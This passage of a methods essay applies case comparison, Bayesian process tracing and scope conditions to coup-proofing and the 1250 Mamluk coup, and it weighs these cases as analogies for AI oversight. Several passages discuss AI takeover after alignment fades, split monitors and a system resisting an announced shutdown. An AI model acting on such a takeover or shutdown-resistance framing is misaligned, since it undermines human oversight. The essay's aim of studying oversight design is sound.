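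This is a reasonable defence of a book about six regimes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to draw a lesson for AI oversight, because they have to generalise beyond those cases. If adding a few more countries is enough to undermine the explanation, applying it to AI systems presumably is too.

A single case can refute a claim that something is necessary or sufficient. Al-Bashir's fall in Sudan shows that rival forces are not sufficient for a ruler's survival. One ruler who survived a serious coup attempt without them would show that they are not necessary. If a developer claimed that split oversight cannot fail because rival forces never did, Sudan would refute the premise. But few careful people claim that a safeguard always works, and one failure barely weakens the claim that it usually works.

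Seawright (2018), in *Beyond Mill*, agrees with the critics that comparing a few cases is a very weak way to establish causes, because it relies on one case to show what would have happened in another. The effect of rival forces on regime A is the difference between A's actual outcome and the outcome it would have had without them. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so the researcher uses regime C's outcome instead. That works only if A, without rival forces, would have done exactly as well as C did.

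Suppose A had an 80% chance of surviving with rival forces and would have had a 70% chance without them, because its ruler was popular. C's ruler was hated, and it had a 50% chance. Comparing A with C would put the effect of rival forces at 30 percentage points, but the actual effect was 10.

Seawright considers four ways to justify using the stand-in. First, differences between individuals roughly cancel out within each group in a large experiment, but a group of one regime has no other members to average over. Second, the differences within a single regime might happen to offset one another, though there is no particular reason to expect this. Third, the two regimes might be identical in everything that matters, which is possible for some chemical samples but not for countries. Fourth, the remaining differences might be too small to matter. People rely on this last justification most often,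 but Seawright objects that it is close to circular, because only a reader who already believes that rival forces are by far the biggest influence on survival will accept that everything else is minor.

The essay tries this out on two conservative American billionaires, David Koch, who has been fairly open about his politics, and John Menard Jr., who has kept quiet. A plausible explanation is that Menard's home-improvement stores could lose customers over politics, whereas Koch's money comes mostly from businesses that sell to other businesses. But the two men also differ in family background, social circle and philanthropy, and it is unclear whether each of these differences would make a man more or less open about his politics. Even identical twins living in the same building would have somewhat different friends and experiences. Comparing countries such as Gabon and Sudan this way is unlikely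 to work if it fails for two American billionaires.

Seawright still wants scholars to compare cases. Doing so makes them sharpen their concepts. M'ba was out of office for two days, for example, so they must decide what "survived" means. Comparison also shows how widespread a causal process is. If close study of one country establishes that a palace guard blocked the plotters, scholars can check whether guards have done the same elsewhere. Comparison can also suggest why one arrangement has different effects in different places. Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier used it this way in a 1991 book on eight Latin American countries that brought labour unions into legal politics. The countries did so in different ways, depending on their earlier circumstances, and their party systems and regimes then developed differently. For someone designing AI monitors, a list of conditions under which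 rival forces failed is probably more useful than a verdict on whether they work, because the designer can test for each condition.

The success of famous books does not by itself vindicate Mill's methods of agreement and difference. Theda Skocpol's study of revolutions endorsed them and remains one of the best-known works in the field. But Kurzman (2025), in *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science*, points out that Mill explicitly rejected their use in social science. Mill meant them for natural sciences such as chemistry. For the study of society, he recommended working more like an astronomer, who cannot experiment on planets but can deduce from a theory what should be visible and then look for it. Few social scientists had heard of the two methods in 1970, but within a decade they were part of the standard training.

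Kurzman finds that the successful comparative studies of the past fifty years drew on the two famous methods, the astronomer's approach, and the looser way Mill did his own empirical research. Kurzman attributes the success of this looser way to creativity, not a recipe. So the reputation of a book like Skocpol's does little to support an argument that consists only of a table of cases.

### Studying every case

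If six cases are too few and a statistical study is too shallow, a researcher can try to study every case there is. Political scientists call this large-N qualitative analysis, where N is the number of cases. The researcher proposes a mechanism, states exactly which cases the claim covers, and counts how many of them fit. They then examine what happened within each case to see whether the mechanism was at work. This last step provides most of the evidence, because a pattern in the count could be a coincidence.

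In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland tested the theory that great powers turn aggressive when they expect to lose trade. He examined 40 periods of crisis and war between 1790 and 1991 and concluded that economic ties played a moderate to strong part in 30 of them. He reported the other 10 too, so he can't be accused of leaving out the unfavorable cases on his list, though critics have disputed which crises belong on it.

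Close reading can also correct measurement errors, sometimes large ones. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) argued that states cannot use nuclear threats to force others to give something up. Their data listed 19 attempts, and ten appeared to have succeeded, which contradicted the theory in more than half the cases. They then examined those ten and concluded that none was a clear case of successful nuclear blackmail. Some were attempts to deter an attack, which is easier. This left the theory with no exceptions. Their conclusion may be correct, but they were judging the exceptions to their own theory, and another scholar, Matthew Kroenig, has contested how they classified the cases. The conclusion would be more convincing if someone who did not know the theory had classified them.

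Studying a long list of cases takes a lot of work. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined more than 70 transitions to democracy, and their accounts typically run to no more than two pages each. Two pages may be enough to show whether crowds forced a ruler out, but hardly enough to show why a colonel changed sides. Some researchers compromise by studying some of the cases in depth and the rest briefly.

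Others shorten the list of cases by narrowing the definition. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way (2022) argue that social revolutions produce long-lasting authoritarian regimes, and find this in 15 of 20 cases. To count as a social revolution, an event must come from below, overthrow the old regime violently, transform the state and begin radical social change. They have good theoretical reasons for this definition, which excludes the Arab Spring, but each restriction makes the finding harder to apply to anything else.

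Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) shows what the approach could offer on rival forces. The book covers 266 coup attempts, too many to study closely. Only 29 were against rulers with a high number of counterweights, meaning forces or institutions able to check the others. Of those 29, 21 failed (72%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 85%). This rate should be compared with the failure rate against rulers who had fewer counterweights. Twenty-nine attempts are also few enough for a researcher to examine individually to check whether the counterweights stopped the plotters.

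## Tracing how one regime fell

Process tracing tests explanations of one case against evidence about the steps that led to its outcome. Suppose a ruler with a palace guard survives a coup attempt. The guard may have blocked the plotters, or the plotters may have quarrelled before they reached the palace. A letter in which one plotter blames the guard for the failure might show which explanation is right, but a table of cases can't, because the ruler had a guard and survived under both explanations.

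How far the letter should change anyone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio. This is the probability of finding the letter if the guard blocked the plotters, divided by the probability of finding it if they quarrelled. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 changes nothing, however vivid the evidence is.

### Four kinds of test

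In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four kinds of test, which differ in what a researcher learns when a hypothesis passes or fails.

A smoking gun is evidence that would rarely turn up unless the explanation were true. Suppose the chance of finding the plotter's letter is 0.20 if the guard blocked the coup and 0.02 if the plotters quarrelled. The likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.02 = 10. A researcher who started at even odds now has odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 10/11 (91%). Failing to find a letter would mean little, because most plotters don't write one. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, which lowers the probability from 50% to 45%.

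A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain plausible. If the guard blocked the plotters, the records should show it in the capital that night, with a probability of, say, 0.95. The guard might easily have been there anyway, so the probability under the rival explanation is 0.50. If the records show the guard somewhere else, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.50 = 0.1, and belief in the explanation falls from 50% to 9%. If they show it in the capital, the ratio is only 1.9, and belief rises to 66%.

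The other two tests are the weakest and the strongest. All the probabilities are invented, and each row starts from a belief of 50%.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if the rival is true | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.02 | 91% | 45% |
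| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 98% | 5% |

The names are useful, but the tests differ only in degree. If the guard nearly always slept in the capital, so that the rival's figure was 0.94, the hoop test would become a very weak straw-in-the-wind test. Passing it would leave belief at about 50%, and failing it would lower belief only to about 45%.

Missing evidence follows the same rule. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* borrows the example of feeling in a pocket for change. Finding none is strong evidence that the pocket holds none, because a hand would almost certainly have felt any coins. A historian who finds no written order for a secret murder has learned much less, because people who plan such a murder carefully don't put the order in writing.

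### The Mamluk coup of 1250

An essay on LessWrong offers the Mamluk coup in Egypt as a precedent for AI takeover. Muslim rulers bought Mamluks, or slave soldiers, as boys, often from the Turkic peoples of the steppe. They converted the boys to Islam, trained them for ten to fifteen years and freed them to serve as an elite. The essay is half joking, but it treats this training as an early attempt at alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. The Mamluks killed their sultan in 1250 and then ruled for 267 years, which the essay takes as a lesson that initial alignment may not last.

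Al-Salih Ayyub, a sultan of Saladin's Ayyubid dynasty, built up this force. Levanoni, in *Shajar al-Durr*, traces his reliance on Mamluks to an earlier betrayal. His army deserted him on campaign and a cousin imprisoned him, but his Mamluks stayed faithful. Once he ruled Egypt, he bought many more and gave them high military posts.

Louis IX of France invaded Egypt in 1249, and al-Salih Ayyub died that November. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death with the help of the army's commander and the eunuch in charge of the Mamluks. The heir, Turanshah, was governing a province in what is now south-eastern Turkey and did not reach the army until late February. In April the Egyptians destroyed Louis's army and captured him, with the Mamluks doing much of the fighting.

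El-Merheb (2024), in *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate*, reconstructs what came next from Arabic chronicles written at or near the time. Turanshah gave the chief offices to followers he had brought with him and dismissed his father's most experienced men. He broke a promise to give Alexandria to Aqtay, the leader of the main Mamluk regiment, the Bahriyya. One chronicler says he drunkenly sliced the tops off candles with his sword and shouted that he would do the same to the Bahriyya. Turanshah had also agreed to release Louis, and peace would have left him free to get rid of his father's officers.

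On 2 May, after a banquet, a Mamluk named Baybars struck Turanshah with a sword, wounded him slightly, panicked and ran. Turanshah declared that the Bahriyya were behind the attack. The Bahriyya now had good reason to think he would kill them if he lived, so they surrounded the wooden tower where he had taken refuge. He called to his other commanders, but nobody rescued him. He came down after Aqtay gave him assurances, and again offered Aqtay Alexandria. He then ran for the Nile, where Baybars killed him.

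The essay wrongly describes the Mamluks capturing Louis while the old sultan, al-Salih Ayyub, lay dying in Cairo. The sultan had died at the army's camp more than four months before the capture. The error matters because how the Mamluks behaved in those months is some of the best evidence about why they rebelled.

The explanation also depends on which event we want to explain. Linda Northrup's chapter *The Bahrī Mamlūk sultanate, 1250–1390* identifies two conditions that favoured the new state: the mamluk institution had matured, and Egypt was becoming the dominant power in the region, with a vital role in world trade. Those conditions may explain how former slaves could found a lasting sultanate, but they can't explain why Turanshah died that May, because they would have been much the same if he had lived until June.

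### Three explanations and what would separate them

The essay mentions three circumstances that could each explain the killing, although it draws its moral mainly from the first.

The first explanation is that trained loyalty failed. The Mamluks obeyed while they were weak or closely supervised, then took what they wanted once they were strong enough. If so, we would expect them to have shown ambition before anyone threatened them and to have taken the first good opportunity. The lesson for AI oversight would be to keep testing a system after release, however well its training went.

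Perhaps, though, Turanshah provoked the coup by threatening to purge the Mamluks, who would have gone on serving if he had let them keep their posts. If so, the plotting should have started after the threats, and other people he had threatened should have joined in or done nothing to stop it, whether or not they had ever been slaves. An overseer who accepted this explanation would worry about announcing a shutdown before being able to carry it out.

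The remaining explanation is a succession crisis. A sultan had died in wartime, his heir was far away, and nobody was clearly in command. If this explanation is right, the danger should have peaked while the throne was empty, and the lesson would be to decide in advance who can give a stop order when the person in charge changes.

The throne was in effect empty from November to February, but the Mamluks did not take it, and Aqtay went to escort the heir to Egypt. This is awkward for the succession explanation, because the coup came later, when Egypt had a recognised sultan who had just won a war. The explanation could still hold if Turanshah had the title but not the power, and Levanoni does think that he never controlled the army or the treasury. But TASO warns that the more someone modifies an explanation to fit awkward facts, the more it needs testing against new ones. Turanshah had to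 write to Shajar al-Durr demanding money and jewels, as a ruler without the treasury would, which fits the modified explanation fairly well. But he also managed to dismiss some of the most powerful men in Egypt, which fits it less well.

The events of the same months are also evidence against the explanation that loyalty failed, but they are weaker evidence, because an ambitious guard might also have helped Turanshah to the throne. Levanoni thinks the Mamluks did so to make him depend on them.

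The other commanders' response is more revealing, but the chronicles disagree about it. Husam al-Din was a freeborn officer whom the old sultan had trusted above almost anyone, and he had cavalry close by. According to the chronicler Ibn Wasil, he and others set out for the main camp, but the Mamluks sent word that Turanshah was already dead. Ibn al-Khazraji's chronicle describes 23 conspirators, some from outside the Bahriyya. In this version, sergeants of another elite corps, the halqa, calmed their soldiers by telling them the attack was for the best, and Husam al-Din showed no enthusiasm for a rescue. El-Merheb suspects a joint coup. If that is right, slave training can't be the main explanation, because men who had never been through it also let the sultan die. Turanshah had dismissed or offended both them and the Mamluks.

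This complicates the claim about split oversight. Turanshah had other forces nearby that might have fought the Bahriyya, but they did not help him. A second force protects a ruler only if its commanders would rather keep him than let the plotters win, and by May Turanshah had given them little reason to prefer him.

After the killing, the conspirators made Shajar al-Durr sultan, on the grounds that she was their master's wife and had run his government. Levanoni thinks that preserving al-Salih Ayyub's system gave the Mamluks a moral justification for the murder. Perhaps their training had worked, but had made them loyal to the man who bought them and not to his son. That would be a different failure from loyalty wearing off, and longer training of the same kind would make it worse. Still, people who have just killed a legitimate ruler have an obvious motive to claim continuity, so their choice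 of Shajar al-Durr is only weak evidence of loyalty to al-Salih Ayyub.

### Putting numbers on the judgement

Bayesian process tracing asks researchers to state how strongly they think each clue favours each explanation. Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman set out the steps in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (2017). They treat a probability as a rational degree of belief given limited information, so it can apply to an event that happened only once. In later work they advise researchers to imagine, for each explanation, a world where it is true, and to ask how surprising the evidence would be there. In an appendix, they reworked Fairfield's earlier study of taxing economic elites in unequal democracies, replacing its hoop tests and smoking guns with explicit Bayesian analysis.

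Here is how such an analysis of the Mamluk coup might begin. The probabilities are illustrative and no historian has proposed them.

| Clue | If trained loyalty failed | If the purge threat provoked the coup | If a succession crisis caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Mamluks left the throne alone until the heir came | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Freeborn commanders did not save the sultan | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
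| A chronicle reports threats to purge the Mamluks | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.045 | 0.378 | 0.050 |

The third clue is weaker than it looks. The killers had strong reason to say that Turanshah had threatened them, whether or not he had, so we would have a fair chance of finding this report under any of the three explanations.

If the three explanations start out equally likely, each one's final probability is its product divided by the sum of all three products, 0.473. The purge threat gets 80%, and the other two get about 10% each. Multiplying down the columns assumes that, under any given explanation, one clue doesn't make another more likely, so the timing of the coup has no row. El-Merheb makes a good case that the conspirators struck just before peace with Louis would have freed Turanshah to act, but the timing is evidence only to someone who already believes the reports that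 he planned a purge.

### Invented numbers and missing explanations

A reader could object that these probabilities are made up. Someone who takes Levanoni's view of the Mamluks' motives could reasonably put the probability that ambitious soldiers would have left the throne alone at 0.7, not 0.3. They might also raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.5 that freeborn commanders would have stood aside, since those commanders might have feared the Bahriyya. Those two changes cut the purge threat from 80% to 63% and raise failed loyalty to 29%. Nothing in the chronicles shows which set of numbers is better.

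Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, examined supporters' claims about the method, including that it makes researchers engage fully with rival explanations and protects them from confirmation bias. Zaks found it a useful framework for research that moves back and forth between theory and evidence, but concluded that it currently introduces more bias than it corrects.

One disputed claim is that the order in which a researcher considers the evidence doesn't matter. Supporters are right about the arithmetic, because multiplying the probabilities in any order gives the same product. But the researcher has to estimate those probabilities, and the order can affect the estimates. Someone who reads about the candles first may find it much less surprising that the other commanders stood by, and so assign it a different probability.

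In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) replied that such doubts rest on misunderstandings, and gave a much more positive account of what the method can do. Zaks answered by applying the method to an invented murder. A witness saw Adam's car near the scene, a credit card receipt put Bertrand at a restaurant in another part of the city, and Bertrand had left the victim a voice message asking for a delivery near the scene. Zaks compared three explanations, starting from equal probabilities: Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to Adam. The method gave the conspiracy a probability of 92%, although no evidence linked the two men to each other or either of them to the killing itself.

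That result is alarming, but much of it comes from the starting probabilities. If a conspiracy starts out a tenth as likely as either man acting alone, the same clues raise its probability to only 54%. The list of hypotheses also leaves out a killer who was neither Adam nor Bertrand. Supporters can fairly say that Bayes' rule worked correctly on bad inputs. Zaks worries that practitioners get too little help noticing bad inputs, and that seems right too.

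Researchers can also skip the numbers and argue in words about which explanation makes a clue less surprising. This avoids false precision, but makes it hard to combine several clues that point in different directions. With written probabilities, a critic can at least find the exact judgement to dispute. Zaks doubts that this safeguard works well, since most reviewers know the subject but not the method. For the Mamluk coup, the numbers are probably most useful for showing that the argument depends on how to read the months before Turanshah arrived, and the 80% is not worth quoting by itself.

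Omitting an explanation can do more harm than using a poor estimate, because the calculation divides all the probability among the listed explanations. Levanoni offers one that the essay leaves out. Ayyubid rulers customarily mixed ethnic groups in their armies and administration to keep a political balance and hold the army's loyalty, but al-Salih Ayyub abandoned this practice and relied on Turkic Mamluks. The Ayyubids therefore seem to have had a precaution, although the essay claims they took none.

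Suppose this fourth explanation gives the three clues probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. If all four explanations start out equally likely, the probability of the purge threat falls from 80% to 50% and the lost balance gets 38%, even though no new evidence has come in. Someone who worked only from the essay's list would also have missed the explanation that bears most directly on split oversight.

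But the lost balance and the purge threat don't exclude each other. The threat could have given the Mamluks a motive, while the missing balance gave them the opportunity. David Collier's *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier’s 2011 Process Tracing Article* credits earlier work by Zaks with showing that rival explanations can be related in several ways, and that the tests are far more valuable when researchers allow for this. Bayes' rule still needs a list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. Bennett and colleagues deal with this by separating causes from hypotheses. "Only the threat mattered", "only the lost balance mattered" and "the threat mattered because the balance was gone" are three hypotheses built from two causes, and at most one of the three is true.

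This fixes the logic but gives the historian more work, because the three hypotheses predict many of the same clues, and a clue that is equally probable under all three can't help to choose between them. It would help to know whether the freeborn commanders thought they could have beaten the Bahriyya, but nobody seems to have recorded this. If they did think so, and stayed put because they hated Turanshah, the lost balance mattered less.

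### Several chronicles, one witness

Historians often trust a story more when several chronicles tell it, but whether they should depends on where each chronicler got it. Under each explanation, the probability that two chronicles both report the threat is the probability that the first does, multiplied by the probability that the second does given that the first did. If the second chronicler copied the first, that second probability is about the same under either explanation, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and the copy adds almost no evidence.

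Ignoring this can make weak evidence look strong. In the illustrative table, a report of the threat favours the purge explanation over each of the others by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If three chronicles repeat the report and the historian counts each as a separate witness, the factor becomes 1.8³, or about 5.8, and the probability of the purge explanation rises from 80% to 93%. If two of the three were copies, the probability should have stayed at 80%.

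The main Arabic account of the coup is Ibn Wasil's. El-Merheb explains that his chief informant was Husam al-Din, a friend at whose house on the Nile he had stayed. Other chroniclers then drew on Ibn Wasil. Ibn al-Khazraji's chronicle often tells events from Husam al-Din's side, sometimes by way of Ibn Wasil and sometimes in direct quotations that Ibn Wasil lacks. Much of the apparent agreement among the sources may therefore come from one man. Turanshah had dismissed Husam al-Din, who went on to serve the regime of the men who killed the sultan, so he had reasons to remember Turanshah as impossible and himself as unable to help.

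A writer can copy only part of an earlier account, so disagreements between the accounts are still informative. Ibn al-Khazraji generally favours Husam al-Din but reports that he made no real effort to save the sultan. A friendly writer would not normally invent something so discreditable, which makes the report more believable. However, El-Merheb thinks this inaction earned Husam al-Din the new rulers' trust, so it may not have looked discreditable at the time.

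Some evidence comes from outside this circle. The candle story is in the chronicle of Sibt ibn al-Jawzi, who also used a lost chronicle by a cousin of the army's commander. Jean de Joinville, a French nobleman who was with Louis, left an account that El-Merheb finds broadly similar to the Muslim ones. Joinville knew independently of Ibn Wasil that the Mamluks had killed their sultan, but his explanation came from Aqtay, who told the French that the Mamluks had struck before Turanshah could purge them. Joinville's account is therefore independent evidence of what the killers said, but very weak evidence of Turanshah's plans.

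Writers can also add to a story as they retell it. Sibt ibn al-Jawzi says that Shajar al-Durr wrote to the officers after Turanshah demanded money from her. A later author says she incited them to kill him. Levanoni accepts that she instigated the murder, and she may well have. But the later account strengthens the case only if its author knew something that Sibt ibn al-Jawzi did not.

### Why this regime fell, and how often others do

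The evidence favours the view that Turanshah's threats turned a powerful guard against him and deprived him of the people who might have stopped it. The essay's moral is not wrong, since the Mamluks did serve one ruler faithfully and kill the next, but "loyalty wore off" is probably a poor description of the change.

Even if we knew for certain that the threat of a purge caused this coup, we still wouldn't know how likely such threats are to cause coups. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide for people who evaluate development projects, notes that the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but can't estimate an intervention's net effect. The threat could have caused this coup even if officers leave without resisting in 19 out of 20 such cases.

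In *Mixing Methods* (2015), Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs offer a Bayesian model that connects the two questions. It combines clues from within individual cases with the pattern of causes and outcomes across many cases, so that each can change what a researcher believes about the other. However, the model requires evidence from other cases, which tracing one coup in more detail can't provide.

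The Mamluks' own history could supply comparison cases. Egypt's 47 Mamluk sultans lasted 5.7 years on average, and according to the essay each new one replaced his predecessor's senior Mamluks with his own men. Turanshah was trying to do roughly the same, and later sultans evidently often managed it. To estimate how dangerous this was, a researcher would have to go through those successions and count how many purges provoked a coup and how many did not.

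## Where a finding about regimes holds

Suppose someone studied the successions of the Mamluk sultans and found that one purge in ten provoked a coup. That rate might hold for other rulers who depended on an elite of slave soldiers. It would be a poor guide to a modern republic, where a president can retire a general on a pension and the general usually leaves peacefully. Anyone using a finding in a new setting has to know its scope conditions, the stated circumstances that must hold for it to apply.

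### A limit or an excuse

*Scope*, a chapter on research methods, introduces the idea with Hooke's law. The force on a spring is proportional to how far it stretches, but only up to a limit, beyond which the spring stays deformed. A deformed spring doesn't refute the law, because engineers can find the limit before they hang a weight.

The sociologists Henry Walker and Bernard Cohen argued in *Scope Statements* (1985) that social theories need stated limits on where they apply before anyone can evaluate them. Without such limits, some case will contradict almost any claim about societies, and the claim's supporters must then give it up or explain the case away. When the limits are stated, only a failure within them counts against the claim.

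An excuse can look like a scope condition, but someone adds it to explain away a case that has already contradicted the finding. In Sudan, the army and the Rapid Support Forces joined to remove al-Bashir in 2019. A believer in counterbalancing might reply that rival forces protect a ruler only while they remain rivals. No case could contradict this, because two forces that join the same coup have by definition stopped being rivals.

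A better condition would be that the commanders of the second force must expect to lose their position if the plotters win, which a researcher can investigate before any coup happens. Sudan seems not to meet this condition, because the commander of the Rapid Support Forces became deputy head of the council that replaced al-Bashir. Anyone who uses the condition to defend the finding must also exclude any ruler who survived although the second force had nothing to lose.

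Excuses have no such drawback, and a few of them can change a result substantially. In De Bruin's data, 21 of the 29 coup attempts against rulers with many counterweights failed. Explaining away four of the eight that succeeded would raise the failure rate from 72% to 84%.

Even when researchers have the mechanism right, its outcome can depend on the setting. Falleti and Lynch (2009) argue in *Context and Causal Mechanisms in Political Analysis* that the same mechanism can operate in many settings but produce different outcomes. They borrow the example of gunpowder, which explodes at a spark only if there is enough of it and the air is not too damp. In a social example, people take the number of others doing something as a sign that it is worth doing. Depending on the setting, this can produce a bank run, the spread of a new drug among doctors or a protest movement.

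Researchers can't tell which features of a setting matter until they have explained the outcome, so they could pick whichever features fit. Falleti and Lynch recognize this problem and answer that theory should identify the relevant features beforehand. Their solution is only as reliable as the theory, which is a good reason to find out how counterbalancing works before deciding which settings it works in.

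### Several ways to fall

A finding can also seem to hold more widely than it does because a word has changed meaning. In 1970 the political scientist Giovanni Sartori called this concept stretching. A concept has an intension, the features something needs to count, and an extension, the things that have those features. To make a concept cover more cases, a writer has to drop some of the features. A writer who stretches the concept adds the cases but still treats them as if they had all the features.

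"Collapse" can refer to coups, revolutions, defeats in war and exits that a government negotiates for itself. A researcher might show that rival forces make coups fail, and a second writer might report that rival forces prevent collapse. A reader might then expect them to help against a revolution, even though the evidence is only about coups.

The number of regimes that failed depends on how failure is defined. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) explained how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria had protected themselves against their own officers. An American-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein in 2003, and rebels drove Bashar al-Assad out of Syria in 2024. Two of the three regimes therefore failed if failure means collapse, but none did if it means a successful coup.

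Pooling different kinds of collapse can also hide an effect. Suppose rival forces cut the number of rulers who fall to coups from 20 in every 100 to 10, but weaken the army so much that the number who fall to rebels or invaders rises from 5 to 15. The total is 25 either way, so a study of "collapse" would find that rival forces have no effect.

Researchers have defined even "coup" differently. Powell and Thyne (2011) compared the definitions used in earlier datasets. One included revolutions, another included coups by mercenaries, and a third covered only coups by regular troops. Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt effort by the military or other insiders to unseat the chief executive, and they count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By that rule, the coup against M'ba in Gabon failed because it lasted only about two days.

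This definition concerns the ruler, but a ruler can fall while the regime survives. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, makes this distinction in a dataset of the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. When an autocrat loses power, the regime continues if someone from the same leadership group takes over. Otherwise the group loses control to elected leaders or to a new autocracy. About half of the regime changes in the data were from one autocracy to another, so a researcher who looked only for new democracies would miss them.

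Geddes, Wright and Frantz also separate autocracies by who holds power: a dominant party, the military as an institution, a royal family or one person. These types tend to end differently. Military regimes are usually the shortest-lived and often negotiate their exit, which Geddes attributes to officers caring more about keeping the army united than about staying in office. Party officials generally do better by staying in power together. A junta that arranges an election and returns to barracks may have given up power willingly, so its exit may not show that any defence failed.

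*From Process to Mechanism* (Falleti and Lynch, 2008) points out that mechanisms, like concepts, differ in extension and intension, so they can be stretched in the same way. "Rivals check each other" applies to armies, companies and courts, but it predicts little about any of them. "A guard fights because the plotters would disband it" applies to fewer cases and predicts who will fight and when.

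### How a second force is supposed to work

Quinlivan says the second force has to be large enough, loyal enough and close enough to fight disloyal troops near the places they must seize. It doesn't have to be as big as the army or able to win a civil war. It should answer to the ruler through some channel other than the defence ministry, and carry weapons that make the army take it seriously. Alongside it, several security agencies watch the army and one another, each with its own line to the leadership.

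From the 1970s, the Saudi government stationed the regular army in new military cities near the borders and kept large National Guard garrisons between the army and the capital. Iraq's Republican Guard had to protect the ruler even during a war. When Iraq sent the Guard's only brigade to take the Iranian city of Khorramshahr in 1980, one unit returned to Baghdad to protect the regime.

The Assads had a limited supply of loyal men because they relied on the Alawites, a religious minority that made up 12% of Syrians, or 120 in every 1,000. Quinlivan calculates that men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4% of the population, so if every Alawite man of that age had served, there would have been 13.7 of them per 1,000 people. Keeping order in Northern Ireland during its conflict took about 20 per 1,000. A ruler in this position can fill a palace guard with loyal men but not a whole army, and so has two forces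 of different reliability.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws heavily on coups in Ghana, treats a coup as a problem of coordination among officers more than a fight. Few of them want to fire on fellow soldiers, and fewer still want to be on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won because officers who believe them will stop resisting, which allows the coup to succeed.

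A small invented example shows where a second force comes in. An officer hears that a coup has begun and must decide whether to resist or stand aside. If the ruler survives, the officer's future is worth 10 after resisting and 6 after standing aside. If the coup succeeds, resisting leaves the officer with 0, and standing aside leaves a future worth *s*. Let *p* be the chance that the coup succeeds, and ignore the officer's own effect on it. Resisting is the better choice when

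10(1 − *p*) > 6(1 − *p*) + *ps*, which simplifies to *p* < 4/(4 + *s*).

An army colonel would do well under a government of army officers, so let *s* be 8. The colonel resists only if the coup's chance of success is below one third. The commander of the palace guard expects the new rulers to disband the guard, so let *s* be 2. The commander resists if the chance is below two thirds. When everyone thinks the coup has an even chance of success, only the commander resists.

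The plotters could try to buy the guard off by promising its commander a future worth 8 as well. But once in power, they would have good reason to get rid of a force built to stop them, and the commander knows this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the plotters can't bind themselves to keep the promise. If they can make a believable offer, as seems to have happened in Sudan, the guard behaves like the colonel.

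The example also shows why speed and appearances matter. Above two thirds, even the guard gives up. When plotters in the Dominican Republic arrested President Donald Reid Cabral in April 1965, most units waited to see who would win. Some members of the National Police, which was meant to counterbalance the army, joined the rebels, while others took off their uniforms and disappeared into the crowds.

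South Vietnam's President Ngo Dinh Diem survived a coup attempt in November 1960. His palace guard kept the attackers out long enough for two loyal divisions to reach Saigon. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, finds the same pattern in data on coups from 1950 to 2017. Coups were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and the results suggest that a presidential guard made capture less likely. Diem was overthrown and killed in another coup in 1963.

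### Coups that succeed

De Bruin has done the most thorough work on whether any of this protects rulers. The data cover security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and come from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news reports and other sources. They record who supervised each force, how it was armed and where it was stationed, so De Bruin could leave out forces that were in no position to stop a coup. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), an interview about the resulting book, De Bruin notes that many earlier studies concentrated on rulers who had counterbalanced and stayed in power. Quinlivan's three regimes, for example, were all chosen as successes.

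The main result of *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) is that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. The raw counts give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Against rulers with many counterweights, eight of 29 attempts succeeded, or 28%. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's book, puts the overall success rate at nearly half. If that means 48% of the 266 attempts in the book, then about 120 of the other 237 succeeded, or 51%.

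The gap is therefore about 23 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 41. This is a large effect if it is real, but the interval is wide and the calculation does not adjust for other differences between the two groups of rulers. Some rulers in the comparison group also had one or two counterweights.

A lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean a safer ruler, either. Suppose a ruler would face ten serious attempts, of which five would succeed. If resentment of a new guard provokes eight more attempts, all of which fail, the success rate drops to 5 out of 18, also 28%, even though five attempts still succeed.

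Statistics on success rates can't exclude this, but evidence from inside the coups can help. De Bruin traced 16 attempts, of which 12 failed and 4 succeeded, and found that counterbalancing worked mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. The popular explanation, that rival forces can't coordinate a plot in secret, mattered much less. So the guards apparently did stop coups. Anyone applying the finding to AI monitors will have to ask what the monitors stand to lose.

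### Coup attempts and civil wars

De Bruin found no sign that rival forces deter coup plots from starting, which an earlier section suggested might be most of their benefit. When she compared rulers with and without such forces, having them was not associated with fewer coup attempts. The odds of an attempt were higher in the year after a ruler created a new force, presumably because officers resented losing money and status to it.

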